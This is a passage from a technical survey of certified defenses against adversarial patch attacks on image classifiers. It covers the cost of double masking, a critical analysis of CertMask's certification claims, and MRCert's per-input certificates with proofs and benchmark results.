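Certification takes the same number of passes however many classes there are, because each run of the network gives predictions for all of them. With 36 masks, it still takes 666 passes. During inference, all the classes share the 36 first-round passes, but each class can have different disagreeing masks, so the chance that at least one class needs many second-round passes grows with the number of classes. If the defense stores the predictions from every pass and reuses them for all the classes, it never needs more than 666 passes.

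In the PatchDEMUX timings, the undefended transformer took a median of 31 ms per MSCOCO image. Double masking took 1.45 seconds for one class and 5.67 seconds for all 80, about 180 times as long as the undefended transformer. With four masks, the time for all 80 classes fell to 0.32 seconds.

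## CertMask: covering each position several times in a single round (2025)

The extensions of double masking to several patches and several labels all keep the second round of masks, which accounts for most of their computation, but CertMask uses only one round. Lyu and colleagues posted the method in November 2025, and it appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. They place the masks so that at least *k* of them hide the patch wherever it is, classify each masked copy of the image once, and choose the label from the vote counts.

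Like PatchCleanser, CertMask works with any base classifier. It puts only one mask on each copy of the image, which leaves more of the picture visible. Against a 32-pixel patch, CertMask uses 48-pixel masks, which hide 4.6% of the image, while two of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks can hide 16.3%. No inference pass depends on the result of another, and every image takes the same number of passes, so an attacker cannot slow the defense down.

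### Turning the patch into a point

Lyu and colleagues restate the covering rule in terms of the patch's center. Along one axis, a mask of width *M* hides a patch of width *p* exactly when the patch's center falls in an interval of length *M* − *p* in the middle of the mask. In two dimensions, this interval becomes a rectangle called the effective coverage area. For a 48-pixel mask and a 32-pixel patch, it measures 16 × 16 pixels.

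To cover every position once, the defender lays these areas edge to edge like tiles. Lyu and colleagues offer two ways to get from single coverage to *k*-fold coverage:

- Replicated tiling uses the same grid of masks *k* times.
- Offset tiling writes *k* as a product *u* × *v* and places the masks *u* times as densely along one axis and *v* times as densely along the other.

With 3 × 2 coverage, the distance between neighboring masks shrinks from 16 pixels to about 5.3 horizontally and 8 vertically. The center of any patch then lies in the effective areas of three columns and two rows of masks, so six masks hide the patch. A mask that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge, so patches near the border get the same coverage as the rest.

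### The decision rule and its results

The rule has three steps:

1. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one label has exactly *k* votes, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the label with the most votes.

The second step assumes that the classifier gives the true label to all *k* copies without the patch, while the attacker pushes the others to a wrong label. The third step is for clean images that the classifier mislabels under a few of the masks.

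Lyu and colleagues used the same kinds of network and the same Cutout training as the PatchCleanser paper. The table shows clean accuracy and reported certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The CertMask results use sixfold offset tiling.

| Base classifier | Patch | CertMask | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 84.1 / 77.6 | 84.1 / 66.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 84.5 / 75.5 | 83.9 / 62.1 |
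| ViT-B/16 | 3% | 84.5 / 74.0 | 83.8 / 59.0 |
| ResNetV2-50 | 2% | 81.7 / 69.8 | 81.6 / 53.0 |
| ResMLP | 2% | 80.0 / 69.8 | 79.4 / 53.8 |

With the vision transformer and a 2% patch, CertMask's reported certified accuracy is 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. The gains for the other two networks are larger, although the abstract calls 13.4 points the largest improvement. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, CertMask's certified accuracy with the transformer is 96.4%, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser. If these figures measured certified recovery, CertMask would be the most accurate defense of its kind by a wide margin.

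### A linear cost in a much larger number of masks

Lyu and colleagues describe CertMask's cost as linear in the number of masks and PatchCleanser's as quadratic. But the two methods use very different numbers of masks. For an image of side *L*, offset tiling needs

⌈*uL* / (*M* − *p*)⌉ × ⌈*vL* / (*M* − *p*)⌉ masks.

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and 3 × 2 coverage, the number of masks is ⌈672/16⌉ × ⌈448/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176. CertMask needs one pass per mask on every image, whereas double masking usually stops after 36 passes and never needs more than 666 if predictions are stored.

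The paper gives neither running times nor the number of masks in each experiment. In the PatchCleanser timings, the transformer took 16.7 ms per pass. At that speed, 1,176 passes would take about 20 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for double masking on an average clean image. Running many masked copies at once would shorten both times. The number of passes grows linearly with the number of masks, as it already did in challenger masking.

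Applying the formula to the other patch and mask sizes in the paper gives similar or much larger numbers:

| Patch | Patch side | Mask side | Masks for 3 × 2 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (CIFAR-10) | 14 | 16 | 75,264 |
| 1% | 22 | 32 | 3,060 |
| 2% | 32 | 48 | 1,176 |
| 2.4% (CIFAR-10) | 35 | 56 | 704 |
| 3% | 39 | 56 | 1,080 |

The first row has more masks than the enlarged image has pixels (50,176), so many would have to be duplicates. The count is so high because a 16-pixel mask is only two pixels wider than the patch, which makes its effective coverage area tiny.

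A better layout would not help much. With 48-pixel masks, the spaced-patch argument for covering sets gives 144 patch positions, no two of which fit under the same mask. Each position needs six masks, so sixfold coverage takes at least 6 × 144 = 864 masks. The six grids in replicated tiling are identical, so the classifier only has to run on one of them. That reduces 1,176 passes to 196, but then the other five grids add no information.

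Larger masks also reduce the number of masks needed. For a 32-pixel patch, the formula gives 4,704 masks at 40 pixels and 48 at 120 pixels. When Lyu and colleagues tested the transformer on ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from about 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks. So when CertMask uses about as many passes as PatchCleanser's first round, its reported certified accuracy is about the same as PatchCleanser's.

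### The theorems prove coverage, not the label

The paper claims necessary and sufficient conditions for certified robustness and states four theorems. The first gives the condition for a mask to hide a patch. The second and third give lower bounds on the number of masks needed for single and *k*-fold coverage, and the fourth shows that replicated tiling uses at most twice the minimum number. None of them refers to the classifier, the true label or the decision rule. To certify recovery, Lyu and colleagues would also have to prove that the rule returns the right label whenever the clean image meets some condition a defender can check.

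It is not enough for the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every mask, though this is the most natural condition, as the following counterexample shows. The counterexample is not from a published critique.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture of a dog correctly under all 1,176 masks. An attacker then adds a patch at a position where exactly six masks hide it. The six copies made with those masks are identical to the clean picture's copies under the same masks, so their votes must go to "dog". The other 1,170 copies show some of the patch, and in the worst case the attacker chooses their labels.

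| Attacker's choice for the 1,170 copies | Dog | Fox | Cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "cat" | 6 | 0 | 1,170 | dog |
| One "dog", the rest "cat" | 7 | 0 | 1,169 | cat |
| Six "fox", the rest "cat" | 6 | 6 | 1,164 | dog or fox |

The rule handles the first attack as intended. In the second, the attacker lets one extra copy keep the right label, so no label has exactly six votes and the rule defaults to the majority label, "cat". In the third, two labels have exactly six votes, and the rule does not specify which one to return.

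The second attack may happen by accident. Fourteen more masks surround the six that hide the patch, and each leaves only a strip or an L-shaped edge of the patch visible, at most seven pixels wide. A classifier may well still output "dog" when so little of the patch is visible. "Dog" would then get more than six votes even if the attacker aimed only for "cat", and the majority rule would decide the output.

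At some positions, more than six masks hide the patch. Lyu and colleagues describe the coverage as exactly *k*-fold, but their theorems concern coverage by at least *k* masks. On a pixel grid, a 48-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch at 17 starting positions per axis, one more than the 16 in the continuous formula. When the mask positions are rounded to whole pixels, eight, nine or twelve masks hide the patch at about 30% of its possible positions. If the attacker places the patch at one of these and makes the classifier label every copy where it is visible "cat", "dog" still gets at least eight votes and the rule again returns "cat".

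A majority vote can protect against a patch only if most copies do not show it, as in de-randomized smoothing. Here, six masks hide the patch, and the other 99.5% of the copies show at least part of it. A different voting rule could stop the attacks in the table, but no rule works for every image whose one-mask predictions are correct, as the two-lamp signal illustrates.

This shows that correct one-mask predictions do not certify CertMask's answer, though CertMask may still label some attacked photographs correctly. Lyu and colleagues do not report accuracy under an actual attack, which could at least have shown how often the rule fails in practice.

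### What the 75.5% may measure

Lyu and colleagues define certified robust accuracy as the share of images for which their certification procedure verifies that no permitted patch changes the prediction. They do not specify that procedure.

The likeliest explanation is that CertMask's figure counts the images that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask. This is an inference from the published numbers. It fits the way certified accuracy changes with *k* in their test on ImageNet, which used the transformer, a 3% patch and 56-pixel masks:

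| Coverage *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| Reported certified accuracy | 78.6% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 74.0% |

Apart from rounding, the masks for sixfold offset tiling include all those for single coverage. An image must pass under every mask, so it has more chances to fail at *k* = 6, and the reported figure is 4.6 points lower than for single coverage. The small rise from *k* = 4 to *k* = 5 is compatible with this because neither mask set contains the other.

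Replicated tiling provides a stricter check of the explanation. Repeating a grid six times cannot change whether the classifier is correct under all the grid's masks, so the result should equal that for *k* = 1. Lyu and colleagues report 82.0% clean accuracy and 78.6% certified accuracy in both cases. This match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other tests based on a single grid could produce the same match.

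The decision rule also explains the clean accuracies better than the paper's suggestion that a higher *k* reduces the number of masks per image. By the paper's own formula, that number grows with *k*. At *k* = 1, one mistaken prediction on a clean image is enough to produce a wrong answer. If 195 masked copies vote "dog" and one votes "fox", "fox" has exactly one vote and the second step returns it. At *k* = 6 with offset tiling, the same mistake does no harm, because a wrong label needs exactly six votes or a majority.

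Published detection results are also close to CertMask's figure. For example, Xiang and colleagues reached 74.3% with 64-pixel masks on the same kind of transformer. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues note that the leading detectors fail to certify about one ImageNet image in four. PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, used masks the same size as CertMask's and certified somewhat less, about 67%, but its training was different.

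If this reading is right, the 75.5% supports a guarantee of detection, which is useful but weaker than recovery. A defender could build a certified detector by replacing the last two steps of the rule with an alarm, and the proof would be the same as for any other covering mask set. The 75.5% should then be compared with the 74.3% for detection, not with PatchCleanser's 62.1% for recovery. CertMask would gain 1.2 points while using about 33 times as many masks. Sixfold coverage would also be unnecessary, because detection needs only one mask over the patch, and each additional mask can lower the certified share but never raise it.

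Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 66.8% for patches up to 130 pixels wide, which is hard to explain even as a detection result. Any mask that hides such a patch covers at least a third of the picture, and in their own test of mask size, accuracy had already fallen to about 62% with 120-pixel masks. PatchCensor certified detection for only 45.6% of images against a patch covering a quarter of the picture. CertMask's masks may not have been enlarged to match the patch. If so, they would no longer have hidden it, and the 66.8% would not be a certified accuracy.

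### No independent check so far

The AAAI publication record lists no correction to CertMask, and there appears to be no released code, author reply or independent assessment. In the MRCert paper of October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still use *PatchCURE* as the state-of-the-art masking-based recovery defense and do not cite CertMask. The omission may be an oversight and is not evidence of an error in CertMask.

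Lyu and colleagues could settle most of the uncertainty by publishing their certification test with a proof that it is sufficient for their decision rule. Until then, PatchCleanser's 62.1% and Greedy Cutout's higher figures remain the safer reference points for certified recovery on ImageNet with a 2% patch.

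## Certifying an image that may already carry a patch (2023–2026)

PatchCleanser's 62.1% on ImageNet is an estimate of the share of images that double masking protects. Xiang and colleagues point out that it provides no guarantee about any individual image a deployed system receives.

A certificate for a deployed input would have to be computed from that input alone, and would guarantee that no patch has changed the label the defense returns. A system could then act on certified labels and handle the others more cautiously.

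### The clean image is one patch away

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, found a way to obtain such a certificate. They assume that every input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch of at most the stated size. If *x*′ is a patched version of *x*, then *x* is also a patched version of *x*′, because pasting the original pixels back over the patch is itself a permitted change. In the notation of the threat model, if *x*′ = **r** ⊙ *x* + (1 − **r**) ⊙ *z*, then

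*x* = **r** ⊙ *x*′ + (1 − **r**) ⊙ *x*.

Let *x̂* be the image the system receives. If a recovery defense *g* provably gives the same label to every image in A(*x̂*), it gives that label to the clean image too. The defender does not need to see the clean image or know where the patch is.

The same reasoning does not work for detection. Suppose all the one-mask predictions on an input agree. One of the masks hides the patch, so the agreed label is the one the classifier gives to the clean image under that mask. That label may be wrong if the mask also hides part of the object, and the attacker then only has to make the other masked copies agree with it. To rule this out, the defender would have to check the clean image as well.

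Yatsura and colleagues worked on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Their defense makes several copies of the picture, hides most of each one, and fills the gaps with an image-completion network. It then segments each copy and takes a majority vote for every pixel. In the five-copy version, a patch can affect at most two copies, so if all five votes for a pixel agree, no patch can overturn the result.

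Yatsura and colleagues also wanted to know how often attacked images would receive a certificate, but nobody can test every attacked version of an image. They tested clean images against two patches, because any image one patch away from an attacked image is at most two patches away from the clean one. If a pixel's label withstands two patches on the clean image, it is certified on every version attacked with one patch. This test needs at least nine copies of the image. In what they call a toy example, with a patch covering 0.1% of the picture, 42.0% of the pixels in a dataset of everyday scenes were labeled correctly and passed the test.

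### A successful patch removes double masking's certificate

Double masking is a recovery defense, so it can use the same idea. The true label is unknown, so the test uses the unmasked prediction *f*(*x̂*) in its place. If every two-mask prediction agrees with *f*(*x̂*), the double-masking theorem guarantees that the defense returns *f*(*x̂*) for every image in A(*x̂*), including the clean one.

In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues proved that this test fails whenever the patch has fooled the base classifier.

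**Claim.** If a clean image *x* passes the two-mask agreement test, then every attacked version *x*′ in A(*x*) with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) fails it.

**Proof.** Some mask *k* covers the patch, so *x* and *x*′ are identical with *k* applied. Because *x* passes the test, the prediction on this masked image is *f*(*x*). For *x*′ to pass, the same prediction would have to equal *f*(*x*′), which is a different label. ∎

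Double masking still returns the right label for *x*′ if *f*(*x*) was right, because the clean image then has two-mask correctness and the theorem covers all its attacked versions. The attacker removes only the certificate, so the operator can no longer tell that the label is safe. Preparing for two patches does not help, because the corresponding test requires agreement under four masks and also compares the results with the unmasked prediction.

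The proof depends on comparing the masked predictions with the prediction on the unmasked image, which PatchCleanser's own algorithm never classifies. A test that compared only the masked predictions with one another would also be valid, though an attacked image could in principle pass it. For that to happen, the classifier would have to label every masked copy correctly, even those that show the whole patch, because it labels the copies that hide the patch correctly. Few patches that fool the classifier on the full image are likely to leave every masked copy correctly labeled.

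### MRCert's four cases

MRCert searches for a mask that makes the label stable, even if the unmasked prediction is wrong. It checks four cases in order and uses the first that applies. The same mask may be used more than once, so agreement under three masks includes agreement under one or two.

| Case | Condition | Label returned | Further condition for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every pair of masks gives the unmasked label | The unmasked label | Every three masks give the unmasked label |
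| 2 | Some mask keeps its label when any two masks are added | The label under that mask | Some mask keeps its label when any three masks are added |
| 3 | Some pair of different masks keeps its label when any two masks are added | The label under that pair | No certificate |
| 4 | None of the above | The unmasked label | No certificate |

Most clean images should fall under case 1. When the predictions agree under two masks, the unmasked label matches the label of a copy without the patch, because some mask hides any patch present. That is a good reason to return the label, but a certificate requires the answer to stay the same on every image in A(*x̂*).

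Agreement under three masks is enough for this. Let *L* be the unmasked label of *x̂*. For any other image in A(*x̂*), let *k* be a mask that covers the area where the two images differ. They are identical once *k* is applied, so the other image also has the label *L* under *k* and keeps it when any two masks are added. If case 1 applies to that image, its unmasked label matches its label under *k*, which is *L*. Otherwise, *k* satisfies the condition of case 2. No other mask can satisfy it with a different label, because adding *k* would change that label to *L*.

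Case 2 is meant for attacked images. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a picture of a dog as "cat". Under the mask that hides the patch, the label is "dog", and it remains "dog" when any two masks are added, so MRCert returns "dog".

Double masking would add only one mask at this point. MRCert adds two because a certificate for an attacked image has to cover images with a second patch, even though the threat model allows only one. The defender does not know which area the attacker changed. A strange square on the left of a picture may be the patch, or it may belong to the real scene while the attacker has altered something on the right, so the clean original may still contain the square. If case 2 added only one mask, a first mask that hid neither patch could pass with a wrong label, because one patch would always remain visible.

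A certificate in case 2 requires agreement under four masks, the first mask and any three others.

**Claim.** Suppose the classifier labels *x̂* as *L* under some mask *i*, and still does when any three masks are added. Then MRCert returns *L* for every image in A(*x̂*), including *x̂* itself.

**Proof.** Take any image *x̂*′ in A(*x̂*), and let *k* be a mask that covers the area where it differs from *x̂*. The two images are identical when *i* and *k* are applied. So *x̂*′ has the label *L* under *i* and *k*, and still has it when any two more masks are added.

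- In case 1, the unmasked label of *x̂*′ equals its label under *i* and *k*, which is *L*.
- In case 2, MRCert returns the label under some mask *m*. That label does not change when *i* and *k* are added, so it is *L*.
- In case 3, MRCert returns the label under two masks. That label does not change when *i* and *k* are added either, so it is again *L*.

Case 4 cannot occur. If *i* and *k* are different masks, they satisfy the condition of case 3. If they are the same mask, it satisfies the condition of case 2. ∎

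In this proof, case 3 gives the right answer for images with two patches. When an actual input falls under case 3, MRCert returns a best-effort label with no guarantee. Case 4 is the last resort, and on an attacked image it may return a label the attacker chose.

### Certifying a clean image and all its patched versions

A defender also wants to know before deployment how many images will keep their certificates under attack. Zhou and colleagues call a clean image round-trip certified if the image and all its patched versions receive certificates. They prove that a clean image meets this condition if the classifier's predictions on it agree under four masks.

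**Claim.** Suppose the base classifier assigns the correct label *y* to a clean image *x*, both unmasked and under every combination of four masks. Then MRCert returns *y* with a certificate for every image in A(*x*), including *x*.

**Proof.** The clean image passes the three-mask test, so it receives a certificate. For an attacked version *x*′, let *k* be a mask that covers the patch. With *k* applied, *x*′ is identical to *x*, so its label is *y* and stays *y* when any three masks are added. This is the condition of the previous claim, with *k* as the first mask. So *x*′ receives a certificate too, and its label is *y*. ∎

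The proof works only if MRCert accepts either certificate condition, regardless of which case supplied the label. Zhou and colleagues state their main theorem this way, but their summary of the algorithm ties each condition to one case. Under the summary's version, a patch could leave all the two-mask predictions unchanged, so that case 1 applies, but change one three-mask prediction. The image would then lose its certificate even though the returned label was still correct.

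The condition for round-trip certification is the same as double masking's condition for two patches. Zhou and colleagues' argument that no defense with a fixed number of masks can certify an attacked image holds only if the defense's test compares the predictions with the unmasked label. The two-patch version of double masking could also issue MRCert's certificates, by the following argument, which is not in their paper. Suppose mask *i* satisfies the four-mask condition and mask *k* covers a further change. The pair *i* and *k* then passes the second round, and any pair with a different label fails when the defense adds *i* and *k*. The same reasoning, with *k* used twice, applies to the three-mask certificate. MRCert's main advance is therefore its new certificate test, more than the four cases it uses to choose the label.

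### Results on clean images

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert and *PatchCURE* on the same transformer, applying column-shaped masks after six of its twelve layers. They also tested a voting defense from the CrossCert paper, after adding Yatsura and colleagues' certificate to it. The table shows results for the ImageNet validation images. The 16-pixel patch covers 0.5% of the picture and the 32-pixel patch covers 2%.

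| Defense | Patch side | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| *PatchCURE* | 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | not possible |
| Voting defense | 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| *PatchCURE* | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| Voting defense | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

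MRCert has almost the same clean accuracy as *PatchCURE*, but its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower for the small patch and 13.9 points lower for the large one. It requires an image to keep its label under three masks instead of two. *PatchCURE* cannot offer round-trip certificates because any patch that fools the undefended base classifier removes the certificate. To offer one for an image, it would have to prove that no patch on that image fools the base classifier, and masking was meant to avoid the need for that proof.

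With the small patch, MRCert certifies 57.8% of the clean images, but only 38.7% of all clean images are guaranteed to keep their certificates under attack. The other 19.1% are guaranteed to keep the right label under attack but may lose their certificates. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of an attack, especially since many clean images never had one.

The low figures for the larger patch probably result from the width of the masks. By *PatchCURE*'s formula for how far a patch can reach, each mask must hide two of the transformer's 14 columns for a 16-pixel patch and three for a 32-pixel patch, so four masks can hide 8 or 12 columns. For the larger patch, round-trip certification therefore requires the classifier to recognize the object from as few as two columns. For a 48-pixel patch, each mask is four columns wide, so four masks can hide the whole picture. Certifying an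 image against two patches is the same condition as MRCert's round trip, and Zhou and colleagues accordingly report that *PatchCURE* cannot certify any image against two 48-pixel patches.

Images that are easier to classify keep their certificates more often. On ImageNette, which has ten dissimilar classes, MRCert's round-trip figures are 87.4% for the small patch and 66.7% for the large one. On CIFAR-10 they are 63.3% and 28.2%, and the voting defense is slightly better for the large patch, at 28.6%.

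Better training might raise these figures. Zhou and colleagues trained the transformer on images with one or two masks, but certification tests it with up to four. They suggest that training designed for masking defenses, such as Saha and colleagues' search for harmful masks, could help.

### Results on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images from each dataset and ran both defenses on the results. For each image, the attack optimized patches against the base classifier from 80 random starts, with 150 steps each, and kept the most damaging one. It ignored the defenses' decision rules.

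| ImageNet, 500 attacked images | MRCert, 16 pixels | *PatchCURE*, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | *PatchCURE*, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Right label with a certificate | 44.2% | 12.8% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Right label with a certificate, where the base classifier was wrong | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |

The last row covers only the attacked images that the base classifier mislabelled. With the small patch, these are 427 of the 500 images, and MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 150 of them. *PatchCURE* certified none, as the theorem predicts. Its 64 certificates with right labels were all for images among the 73 that the base classifier still labelled correctly.

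With the large patch, the base classifier was wrong on every image. *PatchCURE* still returned the right label for 62.2% of them but could not certify any. MRCert returned the right label less often (49.0%) and certified about half of those labels. *PatchCURE* is therefore the better choice for a system that only needs a label. MRCert is useful when the system treats certified and uncertified labels differently, for example by asking a person to check the uncertified ones.

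An attack aimed at the certificates could probably remove more of them. Round-trip certification provides the guaranteed minimum, covering 38.7% of all ImageNet images for the small patch. The 35.1% in the table can be lower than this because it excludes images on which the attack failed, which are likely the easiest to certify.

### The cost of a certificate

MRCert took 34 hours to certify the ImageNet validation set on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues point out that other defenses take about as long, including PatchCleanser at 38 to 40 hours. But PatchCleanser certifies images before deployment, whereas a certificate for an image received during deployment has to be ready when the system uses the label.

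The column-shaped masks limit the amount of computation. For a 16-pixel patch there are 13 masks, which form 1,092 combinations of up to four, and each combination requires running only the last six layers of the transformer. An image that passes the three-mask test requires 377 combinations, about a third of the total. The standard set of 36 square masks would hide less of the image, but it has 66,711 combinations of up to four.

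### A certified label can still be wrong

The certificate guarantees that the defense would give the clean image the same label, but not that the label is correct. Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that the base classifier is right on the clean image, but a deployed system cannot check this. If the classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another under every combination of masks, the defense certifies the wrong breed, whether or not the image carries a patch.

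Zhou and colleagues do not report how often this happens, since their certified figures include only correct labels. However, clean accuracy limits how often it can happen. A certified label on an attacked image is always the label that the defense gives to the clean image, so it can be wrong only if the defense also mislabels the clean image. MRCert mislabels 18.7% of the clean ImageNet images, so at most 18.7% can get a wrong certified label when attacked. For the voting defense, the limit is 28.6%.

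The actual share is probably much smaller, because predictions that agree under many masks are usually right. Huang and colleagues measured this for PatchCensor, which checks unlabelled inputs for agreement under one mask. With masks for a 2% patch and no further training, 73.5% of clean ImageNet images passed, and 91.35% of those had the right label. With masks for a patch covering a quarter of the image, only 39.1% passed, but 94.8% of those were right. Agreement under three or four masks is also a strict test, so it should be at least as reliable as agreement under one mask of the same size. The error rate depends on the task. For the 2% patch, about 1% of the German road signs that passed had the wrong label, compared with almost 9% of the ImageNet images.

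The certificate also depends on the input being at most one permitted patch away from a clean image. If the patch is larger than permitted, or if there are two, the clean image may not belong to A(*x̂*), and the certified label may differ from the one the defense would give the clean image. Within the threat model, an attacker who wants a certified wrong label has to find a scene that the defense already mislabels without a patch.
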